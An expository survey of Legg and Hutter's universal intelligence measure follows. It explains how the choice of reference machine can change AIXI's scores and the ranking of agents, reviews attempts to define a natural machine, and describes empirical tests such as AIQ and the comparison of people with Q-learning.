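A score can be within ε of the highest possible and still be low. Leike and Hutter prove the result for computable policies with the dogmatic prior. On that prior, π scores exactly what it scored on the old mixture, because ν and ξ are identical for an agent that follows π. If π is the policy of doing nothing and it scored 0.3 before, it still scores 0.3, but policies that depart from it early now score close to zero. The dogmatic prior therefore raises π in the ranking by lowering the scores of other policies, whereas the environment that rewards obedience raises π's own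 score to nearly 1.

AIXI's low scores also come in two kinds. When the examiner's mixture punishes AIXI's first action, AIXI's score is close to zero, but no policy that starts with the same action scores higher. When AIXI has a dogmatic prior, its score is close to the minimum possible on the examiner's mixture, and that minimum may be well above zero.

The order of two policies depends on the reference machine even more than their scores do. Suppose the policies agree until round $k$ and then choose different actions after a history that both can reach. The buddy environment from the proof about Pareto optimality reproduces that history, then sends one policy to heaven and the other to hell. No environment can separate them further, because they earn the same before round $k$. If the reference machine gives the buddy environment 127/128 of the weight, the other environments can't make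 up the difference, so the policy sent to heaven ranks higher. Swapping heaven and hell puts the other policy ahead. The choice of reference machine can therefore put any two such policies in either order, as long as rewards from round $k$ onwards still count.

Some properties hold on every reference machine. Policies that agree for long enough get nearly equal discounted scores, a policy's value in any particular environment does not change with the machine, and AIXI ranks first if it uses the same mixture as the examiner.

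### Which results apply to the 2007 definition

Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition admits only computable environments, weights each by the length of its shortest program, and limits the total reward instead of discounting. Leike and Hutter's theorems use a wider class of environments, allow any universal prior, and discount future rewards.

The simplest constructions need only small changes to work with the original 2007 score. The environments that punish AIXI's first action or reward obeying a computable policy are both computable, but their rewards have to shrink, for example to $2^{-k}$ in round $k$, so that the total stays within the limit. The weight of the chosen environment falls to 1/2, because the 2007 formula counts only the shortest program for each environment and no program can be shorter than one bit. Hibbard's machine provides exactly this weight. If the programs for all other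 environments start with eleven zeros on this machine, AIXI scores at most 1/2048, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 1/2.

The indifference prior does not carry over directly, since it needs a finite lifetime and the 2007 definition has none.

The dogmatic prior is a harder case because its environment ν imitates the universal mixture, which no program can compute exactly, so ν is not in the 2007 class. Leike's later version of the proof solves this by giving each environment a copy with a trap and moving most of the original's weight to the copy. If an environment is computable, so is its copy, and the copy never gives more reward than the original.

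Leike's construction still differs from the 2007 formula in two ways. Leike sets the weights directly, while the formula takes them from shortest programs. Also, environments that differ only after the agent departs from π share a copy, which the formula counts once instead of adding up its weights. Hibbard ran into a similar difficulty in the extended version of his paper when he considered building a machine on which all agents would score nearly the same.

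The lack of a discount also weakens the threat. If the total reward cannot exceed 1, the reward that AIXI can still expect from following π eventually shrinks towards zero, and AIXI may then stop following it. A discount would have made the remaining rewards negligible by then, but under the 2007 definition they may still be large. For example, an environment could give a reward of 1 the first time the agent presses a button, however late that is. If π never presses the button, AIXI could follow π for 90 rounds and still collect the full reward in round 91. Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI scores nearly the same as π therefore does not work here without changes.

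## The search for a natural reference machine

The obvious reply to these results is that nobody would choose such machines, since each is an ordinary universal machine with a special rule added, such as a trap for any agent that leaves the left table. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind the dogmatic and indifference priors are unnatural, and offer them as guidance for finding a natural one. That search needs a criterion for naturalness, because a list of forbidden machines would never be complete.

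Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* compares two universal machines using a string $s$ produced by a million tosses of a fair coin. On an ordinary machine, a program for $s$ almost certainly needs about a million bits, so a random program prints $s$ with a probability of roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The second machine prints $s$ if its program is the single bit 0, and if the program starts with a 1, it runs the rest on the ordinary machine. It is therefore also universal, but a random program prints $s$ on it with a probability of more than one half. Müller considers the first probability clearly better on intuitive grounds and looks for a mathematical reason to prefer it.

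### Counting states and symbols

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's number of internal states and tape symbols. A Turing machine has at most one rule for each combination of state and symbol, so a machine with 5 states and 4 symbols has at most 20 rules. Each rule either halts the machine or picks one of 5 next states, 4 symbols to write and 2 directions to move, which makes 41 possibilities. The table therefore holds about 107 bits. It cannot store the results of a million coin tosses, so the limit excludes Müller's second machine, just as it excludes Hibbard's chess machine.

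A trap for any agent that ever acts takes very few rules, so a limit on the number of rules in the reference machine would still allow one unless the limit were tight. An examiner could insist on the smallest universal machine, but would then have to explain why the number of rules matters. That measure is specific to Turing's way of describing computation. Programming languages and cellular automata are just as powerful, and ranking them by the length of their own definitions would favour other machines. A machine with very few rules may also need long, roundabout programs for tasks that people find simple.

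Counting states and symbols also fails to single out one machine. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout a machine's rule table produces another machine with the same number of states and symbols. Each string has the same complexity on the new machine as its swapped version had on the original. If a 1 on the tape stands for a reward, the swap also turns programs for heaven into programs for hell.

### Short compilers in both directions

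Leike and Hutter discuss another criterion, which goes back to Hutter's 2005 book and admits a machine only if an ordinary machine $U$ can run its programs with few extra bits. One can also require the reverse, that the new machine can run $U$'s programs with few extra bits. Müller's second machine meets the reverse requirement, because it needs only a 1 in front of each ordinary program, but it fails the original criterion, because $U$ would need the million coin tosses as additional data.

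Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on these compiler constants for their own machines. In the table, $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ simulate itself.

| Machine | Extra bits to run it on $U$ | Extra bits to run $U$ on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of $m$ rounds | $K(U) + K(m)$ + a constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π with threshold ε | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + a constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

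The criterion excludes the indifference prior if the agent's lifetime is long. For a lifetime of a million rounds, every program on that machine must start with a million-bit key, so any reasonable limit would exclude the machine. For the ten-round game with two tables, the key has only ten bits, so a reasonable limit might not exclude it.

The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. If π is "do nothing", $K(\pi)$ is tiny, and a threshold of 1/128 adds only seven bits in the other direction. That leaves $K(U)$ as the only sizeable term. But $K(U)$ also appears in the bound for a harmless variation of $U$, such as a machine that ignores the first bit of every program and otherwise behaves like $U$. A limit strict enough to exclude the dogmatic machine would therefore also exclude most harmless alternatives to $U$. These figures are upper bounds, so the true compilers may be even shorter.

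Tightening the reverse test does not help either. With a limit of one bit, a machine can still use $U$ to run programs that start with 1 and add the trap to programs that start with 0, which gives the trap half of the weight. In the ten-round game, this lowers the value of trying the right table from $5.60 to $2.80, while staying left is still worth $5.00, so AIXI never leaves the left table. A limit of zero bits would allow only $U$ itself.

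Leike and Hutter themselves object that the criterion only moves the choice to the first machine, $U$, which someone must pick before measuring any compiler. This is clearest when the criterion requires short compilers in both directions, because if the dogmatic machine passes with the ordinary one as the standard, the ordinary one also passes with the dogmatic one as the standard. Short compilers can therefore show that two machines are similar, but not that either is natural.

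### A random walk among machines

Müller tried to do without a first machine. Legg and Hutter already knew of an early version of this work in 2007, and wrote that nobody had yet found an elegant solution. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to emulate, as his second machine is. If every universal machine had a weight that reflected how easily the others could emulate it, one could average over all of them:

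$$P(s) = \sum_{U} \mu(U)\,P_U(s),$$

where $P_U(s)$ is the probability that a random program makes $U$ print $s$, and $\mu(U)$ is the weight of $U$.

Müller defines the weights by a random walk that visits only universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit. It then treats the rest of its input as some machine would treat a whole program, and the walk moves to that machine. For example, Müller's second machine behaves exactly like the ordinary one after a 1, but can only print $s$ after a 0. It is no longer universal after a 0, so the walk takes the 1. If both bits lead to universal machines, each has a probability of one half.

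The hope is that the share of time the walk spends at each machine settles to a fixed number, whatever the starting point. These shares would form a stationary distribution. Suppose there were only two machines, and the walk moved from the ordinary one to the odd one with probability 1/1000 per step and back with probability 1/2. It would then spend an average of one step in 501 at the odd machine.

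With all universal machines included, the shares do not settle. Müller proves this with a sequence of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$. Machine $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all 0, it goes on as an ordinary universal machine, which makes every $M_i$ universal. Otherwise it goes on as $M_{i+1}$. The walk moves from $M_1$ to $M_2$ with a probability of 1/2, from $M_2$ to $M_3$ with 3/4, and from $M_3$ to $M_4$ with 7/8. The probability that it follows the sequence for ever is the product

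$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac78 \cdots \approx 0.29.$$

A walk that starts at $M_1$ therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning. Since the walk can reach any universal machine from any other, every machine's long-run share is zero, and no set of weights adds up to 1. Müller compares $M_1$ to a computer virus because each machine in the sequence mostly turns into a slightly altered copy of itself.

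The walk does settle on some smaller sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the set switches to the same universal machine whenever a chosen string, the reset word, appears in its input. With a three-bit word, there is always at least a 1/8 chance that the next three bits cause a reset, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But somebody has to choose the word and the machine, and different choices give different weights.

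Müller traces the failure to the freedom to rename strings. Any computable rule that gives every string a new name also turns each machine into a renamed version that outputs the new names. If one machine leads to another, its renamed version leads to the other's renamed version, so the walk keeps the same structure. When the set contains all universal machines, each string therefore has the same probability as infinitely many others, which can only be zero. When the set is small enough for the walk to settle, renaming produces another set that works just as well but favours different strings.

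Names of this kind are unavoidable. In Müller's example, someone writing down the state of a box of gas in bits could list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and the two strings may differ in complexity. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His proofs cover only the random walk, and the broader conclusion assumes that a natural criterion must treat all encodings alike. This assumption seems reasonable, because rejecting it requires explaining why one encoding is special, which is no easier than explaining why one machine is.

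### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Renaming is less of a problem with finitely many names. An agent's actions, observations and rewards come from finite sets, so one can build a reference machine that treats certain relabellings of them alike.

Legg and Veness did this for the sign of the reward. In their test, rewards run from −100 to +100, and the first bit of each environment's program determines whether the machine reverses the sign of all rewards. An agent that acts at random gains as much on average in one version as it loses in the other, so its expected score is zero. Legg and Veness credit this baseline to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe. On Leike and Hutter's scale from 0 to 1, the random agent scores one half under a symmetric prior.

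Samuel Alexander and Hutter work out the theory in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and admit computable environments whose expected total reward stays in that range. Every environment μ has a dual $\bar\mu$, which is μ with the sign of every reward reversed. Every policy π also has a dual $\bar\pi$, which acts as π would if the rewards it had received had the opposite sign. Replacing both the policy and the environment with their duals reverses the sign of the expected total reward, so $V^{\bar\pi}_{\bar\mu} = -V^{\pi}_{\mu}$.

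A reference machine is symmetric if μ and $\bar\mu$ always have the same complexity. Almost any universal machine can be made symmetric by requiring each program to start with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the program as before. After NEG, it runs the program with all rewards reversed. On such a machine,

$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\bar\pi}_{\mu} = -\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\bar\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\bar\mu} = -\Upsilon(\pi).$$

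The second step uses $V^{\bar\pi}_{\mu} = -V^{\pi}_{\bar\mu}$ and the equal complexities of $\mu$ and $\bar\mu$. The last step holds because taking the dual of every admitted environment gives the same environments in a different order.

Alexander and Hutter also argue informally that a good measure should have this property. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start, then acts as π if it lands heads and as $\bar\pi$ if it lands tails. Its score should be the average of the scores of π and $\bar\pi$. Swapping heads and tails turns the agent into its own dual but makes no real difference, so the agent and its dual should score the same. If an agent and its dual can score the same only when both score zero, the average must be zero, and π and $\bar\pi$ must have opposite scores. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) makes the averaging step rigorous by constructing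 such mixed agents and proving that their intelligence is the weighted average of their parts' intelligences.

On a symmetric machine, every policy that ignores rewards scores exactly zero, because it is its own dual. These policies include "always guess one" from the Two Coins Game and the counting policy, which looks at the coins but not at the money. With two-headed coins, the counting policy earned 0.9. In the dual game, where each correct guess costs a thousandth of the prize money, it loses 0.9. Its eightfold lead over "always guess one" disappears. A policy that repeats whichever guess has earned the most does better, because it collects the prize money in one game and avoids most of the losses in the other. Scoring policies this way makes sense if intelligence includes finding out what the task is, but it gives no credit to a capable program with a fixed goal.

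An agent that gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test must know the right answers. Similarly, an agent with a strongly negative score must be as good at finding punishments as a high-scoring agent is at finding rewards. Alexander and Hutter regard the score as a measure of performance and its absolute value as an equally valid measure of the ability to push rewards to either extreme.

Symmetry fixes the zero point of the scale. An examiner can no longer raise every policy's score to 0.992 by giving heaven most of the weight, because hell must weigh the same, and no symmetric machine can give "do nothing" a score close to 1. But a symmetric machine can still give almost all of the weight to heaven and hell together. They cancel out, so every score is close to zero and doing nothing again scores nearly as well as the best policy.

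A symmetric machine can also favour a much stranger pair of environments. Alexander and Hutter describe an environment that gives a reward of 0.01 and then waits for the agent to submit a computer program. If the agent submits one, the environment deducts 0.51, runs the program, and gives a reward of 1 if it ever halts. Suppose this environment and its dual dominate the agent's score under a symmetric machine, and the agent submits a program only after an opening reward of +0.01. The agent gains 0.5 in the original environment if the program halts and loses 0.5 if it doesn't, and it loses 0.01 in the dual. Whether its score is positive therefore depends on whether the program halts, which no general method can determine.

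The opening reward lets the agent identify which of the two environments it is in, and the same trick revives the dogmatic prior. Without such a signal, the threat of punishment for disobedience in a trap is offset by the prospect of heaven for disobedience in its dual. But if the trap opens with a reward of 0.01 and its dual with −0.01, AIXI can rule out the dual immediately in any environment that opens with 0.01, so nothing offsets the trap's threat.

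Symmetry between actions has a similar gap. Alexander and Hutter leave as an exercise the proof that a machine can give an environment the same complexity however the actions are relabelled. Such a machine cannot give more weight to a trap for leaving the left table than to a trap for leaving the right one. But if both traps have great weight, AIXI can choose either table in the first round and is then stuck with it. For example, one reward at the left table rules out the trap for leaving the right table, but not the trap for leaving the left one.

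### Intuition, objectivity and prior knowledge

Rathmanner and Hutter defend an intuitive notion of naturalness. In its favour, people easily recognise a contrived machine, and Leike and Hutter rely on the same intuition when they call their own machines unnatural. This intuitive notion may be enough for prediction, because choosing one sensible machine over another adds only a limited number of errors.

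Requiring a natural machine is not enough to settle a ranking of agents, because different natural machines favour different environments. Legg and Veness point out that if the reference machine resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists, environments that lists describe compactly will count for more. A machine like Prolog, a language for logical rules, would favour environments with a logical structure. A very simple machine would emphasise small abstract puzzles like those in some IQ tests. None of these machines is contrived, yet a designer would work on different skills to raise an agent's score on each. Theorists usually just fix some machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* fixes both the machine and the encoding of environments as bits, the other choice that Müller considered unavoidable.

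In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) takes Leike and Hutter's results as a sign of a deeper mistake. What software does depends on the hardware or program that interprets it. A claim about the software alone is therefore subjective, and AIXI is optimal only under a particular interpretation. Bennett calls the mistake computational dualism, after Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. In AI, he argues, software has replaced the mind and the interpreter has replaced the gland.

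This criticism applies better to AIXI than to the score. AIXI's behaviour depends on its reference machine, but the score applies to a policy, which specifies what the agent does regardless of what interprets its software. The score is subjective because of the weights on the environments, and scoring an agent together with its hardware would still require weights.

Bennett proposes replacing simplicity with what he calls weakness. He describes the world with a vocabulary of facts, each true in some states of the world and false in others. A statement is a set of facts that can be true together, and its weakness is the number of statements that include it. A learner should choose the weakest rule that gives exactly the right answers in the known examples, because an explanation should be no more specific than necessary. Bennett proves that no other criterion lets a learner learn from fewer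 examples if all tasks are equally likely and the vocabulary is fixed.

The result then depends on the choice of vocabulary, as it did before on the choice of reference machine. Suppose a learner knows that the right answer was yes on a warm, rainy day and no on a cold, dry one. The rule might be "rain" or "warm". With the words "rain", "dry", "warm" and "cold", three statements include "rain" (rain alone, rain and warm, rain and cold), and three include "warm", so the two rules tie. If the word "sleet" is added for days that are both rainy and cold, five statements include "rain" and three include "warm", so the learner chooses "rain". Adding "fine" for warm, dry days instead would make the learner choose "warm", even though the weather is the same in all three cases.

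Bennett could reply that an agent's body determines its vocabulary. He suggests, for example, using all the facts about one particular computer. That would make weakness objective for that computer, but agents with different bodies would have different vocabularies, and anyone comparing them would have to choose a common one. The assumption that all tasks are equally likely also depends on the vocabulary, because the vocabulary determines which tasks exist.

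Leike and Hutter instead conclude, citing Peter Sunehag and Hutter, that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of reference machine. If the machine expresses what someone already knows or believes about the world, there is no more reason to expect a natural machine than a natural set of beliefs. An AIXI that never leaves the left table is then reasoning correctly from a false belief about a trap. Two examiners who rank the same agents differently then disagree about which worlds are likely, and they can at least discuss that disagreement.

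This is the most convincing of the three positions, because it does not need the criterion that no one has managed to find. However, a score means little unless the examiner also names the machine, and an examiner could choose a machine that favours a particular agent. This would be harder if the machine were fixed before the examiner saw the agents.

Legg and Veness argue that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge comes up in the test about as often as it would in reality. A moderately complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. But such machines are far harder to develop, and for their first tests they chose a very simple one.

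## Attempts to run the score as a test

The universal intelligence score is an infinite sum of uncomputable terms, so a tester can't calculate it exactly but can estimate it by sampling. In their 2011 test, Legg and Veness generate environment programs at random, let the agent interact with each for a fixed number of rounds, and average its rewards. They call this average the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

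### How sampling supplies the weights

To draw a program, the tester in effect tosses a fair coin for each bit until the program is complete. A particular program of 4 bits then comes up with a probability of 1/16, and one of 12 bits with a probability of 1/4096. Short programs appear more often by exactly the factor that Legg and Hutter's formula would give them, so a plain average is enough:

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}.$$

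Here $p_1,\dots,p_N$ are the sampled programs, and $\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the reward the agent collects in a single run of program $p_i$. Weighting the programs by length again would count simplicity twice.

The two methods agree on the three coin games. In 4,096 draws, the 4-bit game with two-headed coins would come up about 256 times, the 6-bit game with fair coins about 64 times and the 12-bit trap about once. The counting policy would earn 256 × 0.9 + 64 × 0.5 = 262.4. Dividing by 4,096 gives 0.064, the same as the policy's weighted sum.

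Unlike the 2007 formula, Legg and Veness's test counts every program for an environment toward its weight, not just the shortest, so the tester doesn't have to find the shortest one. Legg and Veness mention that Hernández-Orallo's C-test needed over two trillion program runs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. However, they never know how complex a sampled environment is, only the length of one program that produces it.

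### The machine and the programs it rejects

Legg and Veness's reference machine runs BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols. The symbols are instructions to move along a tape, add 1 to a cell or subtract 1 from it, read input, write output, and start or end a loop. Any string of symbols is a valid program, so programs are easy to sample. Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random value, so that environments can involve chance.

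In each round, the machine puts the agent's latest and earlier actions on the input tape and runs the program. The first symbol the program writes is the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and the next is the observation. For example, the two-symbol program ",." reads an action and writes it as the reward. If larger symbols stand for larger rewards, the agent only has to discover that the highest-numbered action brings the highest reward. In the sign-reversed version of the program, the lowest-numbered action does.

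Because some programs never finish a round, Legg and Veness allow 1,000 steps per round and discard any program that needs more. The machine also ends the round when a program tries to write more output than the round requires, and about 90% of programs then finish in time. Legg and Veness also delete code that cancels itself out, such as a plus followed by a minus, and discard programs that lack either a read or a write instruction.

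The last rule, which removes programs that never read the agent's actions, does little harm. Such a program gives the same rewards whatever the agent does, and a matching program gives the same rewards with the sign reversed. Each pair adds zero to every agent's expected score, so removing it only multiplies all expected scores by the same factor. The time limit is a more serious change, because a short program can require a very long computation. However, Legg and Veness saw no measurable effect when they raised the limit.

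They also dropped the rule that an environment's total reward cannot exceed 1, because nobody can tell whether a random program obeys it. Instead, every run has a fixed number of rounds. All rounds count equally, because geometric discounting would have given the least weight to the late rounds, when the agent has learned the most.

### Scores of the 2011 agents

Legg and Veness compared six agents, all small programs by today's standards. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq ignores observations and usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far. Three agents use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates of the future reward from each action in each situation and updates it as rewards arrive. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) also credits earlier actions for a later reward, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by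 learning a limited model of its environment and planning with simulations of possible futures.

Each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs per test, except MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. The machine had five symbols, and runs lasted from 1,000 to 100,000 rounds. Legg and Veness tried many settings for each agent and reported the best. In the longest runs, the agents ranked as they had expected, from lowest to highest: Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI.

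Random scored zero. Legg and Veness give the other scores only in a graph, with error bars for approximate 95% confidence intervals. The graph's axis runs from 35 to 60, so Freq covers more than half the distance from Random to MC-AIXI, even though it ignores its observations. This suggests that in many of the sampled environments an agent can do well by finding one good action and repeating it.

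All scores fell in shorter runs. The other agents stayed in the same order, but MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead. Attempts to modify it for short runs failed. In runs of 50,000 rounds, giving MC-AIXI more simulations consistently raised its score. Increasing its model's context depth (how much recent history the model can use) seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, but the error bars were too wide to be sure.

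Halving the sampling error just by adding programs takes four times as many, so Legg and Veness changed how they sampled. They grouped programs by length and symbol patterns, sampled more heavily where scores varied most, and corrected for group size. This made the test about four times as efficient. It also cut the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% of the sample to 20%. Longer programs are hard to check by eye. Legg and Veness found many 30-symbol environments incomprehensible, though they found those with under five symbols uninteresting.

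Legg and Veness then varied the BF machine, trying 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, enlarging the observations, and swapping the order of observation and reward on the tape. The agents took longer to learn with more actions or larger observations, but the results were otherwise much the same. Legg and Veness concluded that the test was fairly robust to minor changes. They called this a single data point, but were somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they had tried.

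### What changed when Vadinský repeated the test

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Ondřej Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiments with newly sampled programs. The table shows how far his best scores differed from the originals.

| Agent | Difference after 1,000 rounds | Difference after 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
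| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | +3.5 ± 1.8 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The agents kept their original order. The larger gaps for MC-AIXI may come from its settings, because Vadinský did not know which ones Legg and Veness had used. He tried 840 combinations. After 100,000 rounds, the weakest group he identified averaged 26.8 and the strongest 51.9. Changing the settings alone can move one agent's score by 25 points, the full height of Legg and Veness's graph.

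Enlarging the observations again made little difference, except to MC-AIXI. Enlarging the set of actions did matter, contrary to the original report. Every agent except Freq lost points as the number of actions grew, MC-AIXI lost the most, and the agents' ranking changed. Vadinský suspects that he had tuned the agents too closely to the five-symbol machine. That explanation would be less worrying than a real dependence on the machine, but telling the two apart would require retuning every agent for every version.

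*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) concludes that the test is reliable overall, but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings. It also finds that the differences between agents are small, perhaps because the environments are not complex enough. A survey from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), still considers the test the most suitable practical one for artificial systems.

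### Adapting the test to the subject

A fixed sample of programs wastes much of a test, because more trivial environments reveal nothing new about a strong agent, and a weak agent can only guess in the hard ones. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an "anytime" test that adjusts the complexity of the environments to the subject's level, as some computerised exams do. An examiner can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test lasts. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted it to work for people, animals and machines, however slow or fast.

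They describe four versions of the test, which differ in whether they include adaptation and whether they include time. The versions that include time depart from Legg and Hutter, whose score ignores how long an agent takes to choose an action. Complex environments also count for more than in the 2007 formula. Environments must respond quickly, distinguish between agents, and be balanced so that their scores can be combined fairly.

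Hernández-Orallo designed a class of environments for this purpose. An agent moves between cells where two characters, Good and Evil, leave positive and negative rewards respectively. The two behave alike apart from the sign of the rewards, so an agent that moves at random has an expected total reward of zero. No sequence of actions can leave the agent stuck with good or bad rewards regardless of what it does next.

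This last condition rules out heaven and hell, and with them the traps that Leike and Hutter used to reverse rankings. The test therefore cannot measure whether an agent avoids irreversible mistakes. The ranking can still depend on how the examiner weights the remaining environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the test measures general intelligence if "unbiased universal machines" generate the environments, which leaves open what makes a machine unbiased.

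### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of this test to 20 people and a Q-learning program. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. The test did not adapt to its subjects or account for their speed.

Each person played seven games, with three cells in the first and nine in the last. The characters Good and Evil each repeated a fixed random sequence of moves, which was longer on average in the larger games. The player saw the whole board but did not know in advance which character was which. Each game lasted from 20 to 80 moves, for a total of 350 moves, or about 20 minutes at four seconds per move. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, with a green upward arrow for a positive reward and a red downward arrow for a negative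 one. Q-learning played the same games through its own interface.

Rewards ranged from −1 to 1. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 20 people, the comparison could have missed a modest difference. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 in favor of the people to about 0.09 in favor of Q-learning.

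The number of cells made no significant difference either, but the complexity of the patterns did. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated complexity from the compressed length of the sequence of moves. Scores fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for the people. Among games of the same size, the correlation was significant at all seven sizes for Q-learning, but at only two for the people. One possible reason is that people carry experience from one game to the next, while the program started afresh each time.

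*Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis from the same project, set out to check whether the difference in scores matched the expected difference in intelligence. The two did not match, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. They acknowledged that several details had favoured the program. For example, they had chosen its two main settings from 400 combinations, with 1,000 practice sessions for each.

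They mainly blamed the weights. A universal prior favours very simple patterns, and they argued that even its complex environments rarely involve rich interaction. They wanted more weight on environments that react to subjects and let them build on earlier knowledge and deal with others. Legg and Veness instead suspected that the games had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. They also objected that the games had not been generated by a universal machine.

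Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, doubts that such comparisons can be fair and argues that existing definitions are centred on humans and unsuitable for empirical comparison of people and AI. A program may pursue only the score, while a person may give up some points to enjoy the game more. Nobody can measure what a reward is worth to a person and compare it with what it is worth to a program. This is a weakness of the 2011 experiment, which could not establish how much the players cared about green arrows.

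Chen also objects that nobody can list every environment, so a test will always be biased towards the ones it includes. Sampling partly answers this objection, because a few thousand random programs can represent an infinite class, but the reference machine still determines how that class is weighted. Chen would instead define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions, but someone would still have to choose what the subject should predict.

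Legg and Veness's full test would be impractical for people. It runs 10,000 programs for 100,000 rounds each, so a person taking four seconds per action would need about 127 years without a break to complete the billion actions. A language model that answers one prompt per round would need to give a billion answers, which may be why there seem to be no published AIQ scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work uses related theory but different tasks. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, tested frontier models on abstraction and prediction, and Hernández-Orallo gave letter series to twelve language models. Neither test measures reward across interactive environments.

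### What a stable ranking can show

The reversal theorems state that some reference machine puts the agents in a different order. A test on BF cannot refute this, since the theorems allow for machines that give a sensible order. Legg and Veness showed that their expected order holds on at least one simple machine that nobody had designed to produce it. This modestly supports Legg and Hutter's claim that natural machines rank simple agents alike. The BF variants add little evidence because they are all closely related, and Vadinský found that switching to even one of them could change the order.

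The error bars show how well the sample represents one machine's environments, but not whether that machine was a good choice. Suppose an examiner removes BF's sign reversal and adds the seven-bit rule that gives one chosen environment 127/128 of the weight. Of 10,000 sampled programs, about 9,922 would then run that environment. The ranking would depend almost entirely on one task, yet its error bars could be very narrow.

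Both groups also judged their tests by whether the agents ranked in the expected order. Legg and Veness counted the expected order as a success for AIQ, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues treated an unexpected tie as a fault in their games. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a new test, but the agents used to calibrate it cannot also provide independent evidence that it works. Someone who keeps revising the environments until people beat Q-learning is choosing the weights to produce that ranking.

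It would be more informative to run the same agents on machines that have little in common. Legg and Veness suggest an interactive version of the C-test's machine, which uses three registers instead of a tape. Machines resembling Lisp and Prolog are other candidates. The experimenters would have to choose the machines in advance and tune every agent equally on each. If the agents ranked in the same order on every machine, that would be good evidence that the order does not depend on the quirks of BF, although the theorems guarantee that some other machines would reverse it.

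## One average over all goals, or skill at a given goal

Even if a set of agents ranked in the same order on every reference machine anyone tried, that order would reflect only their average success across environments that each set their own reward. It would not measure how well an agent does on one stated utility function, such as the number of paperclips it makes.

The definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected from psychologists include both skill at a given goal and general ability. R. J. Sternberg defined intelligence as a person's skill at getting what they want out of life, and noted that some people want good grades while others want to play basketball or act. D. K. Simonton described a cluster of abilities that lead to success in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter listed both among ten definitions that they thought took a similar perspective. A machine,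 however, can have one of these kinds of ability and completely lack the other.

### Many goals and one number

The table shows the expected utility of three policies in one round of the Two Coins Game with two-headed coins. Each column has its own utility function, which is 1 if the round goes as the heading describes and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Win the round | Lose the round | Guess 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
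| Always guess 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always guess 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guess at random | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Someone who cares about only one of these goals can ignore the other columns. Legg and Hutter's class contains an environment for each column, with the same coins but a different reward rule, and their score combines the columns into one number per policy. If the environment that rewards winning has a weight of 1/4 and the other two have 1/16 each, "always guess 2" scores 0.25, random guessing 0.15 and "always guess 1" 0.13. With equal weights, "always guess 1" scores highest. A learner that discovers which guess is rewarded and then repeats it does well in all three environments, so it also does well on the average.

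For a stated utility function $u$, the measure that corresponds to the universal intelligence score is

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(u)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}[u],$$

where $\mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}[u]$ is the expected utility when π acts in ν. Once ξ is fixed, the score gives each policy one number, while this measure gives it a number for every utility function.

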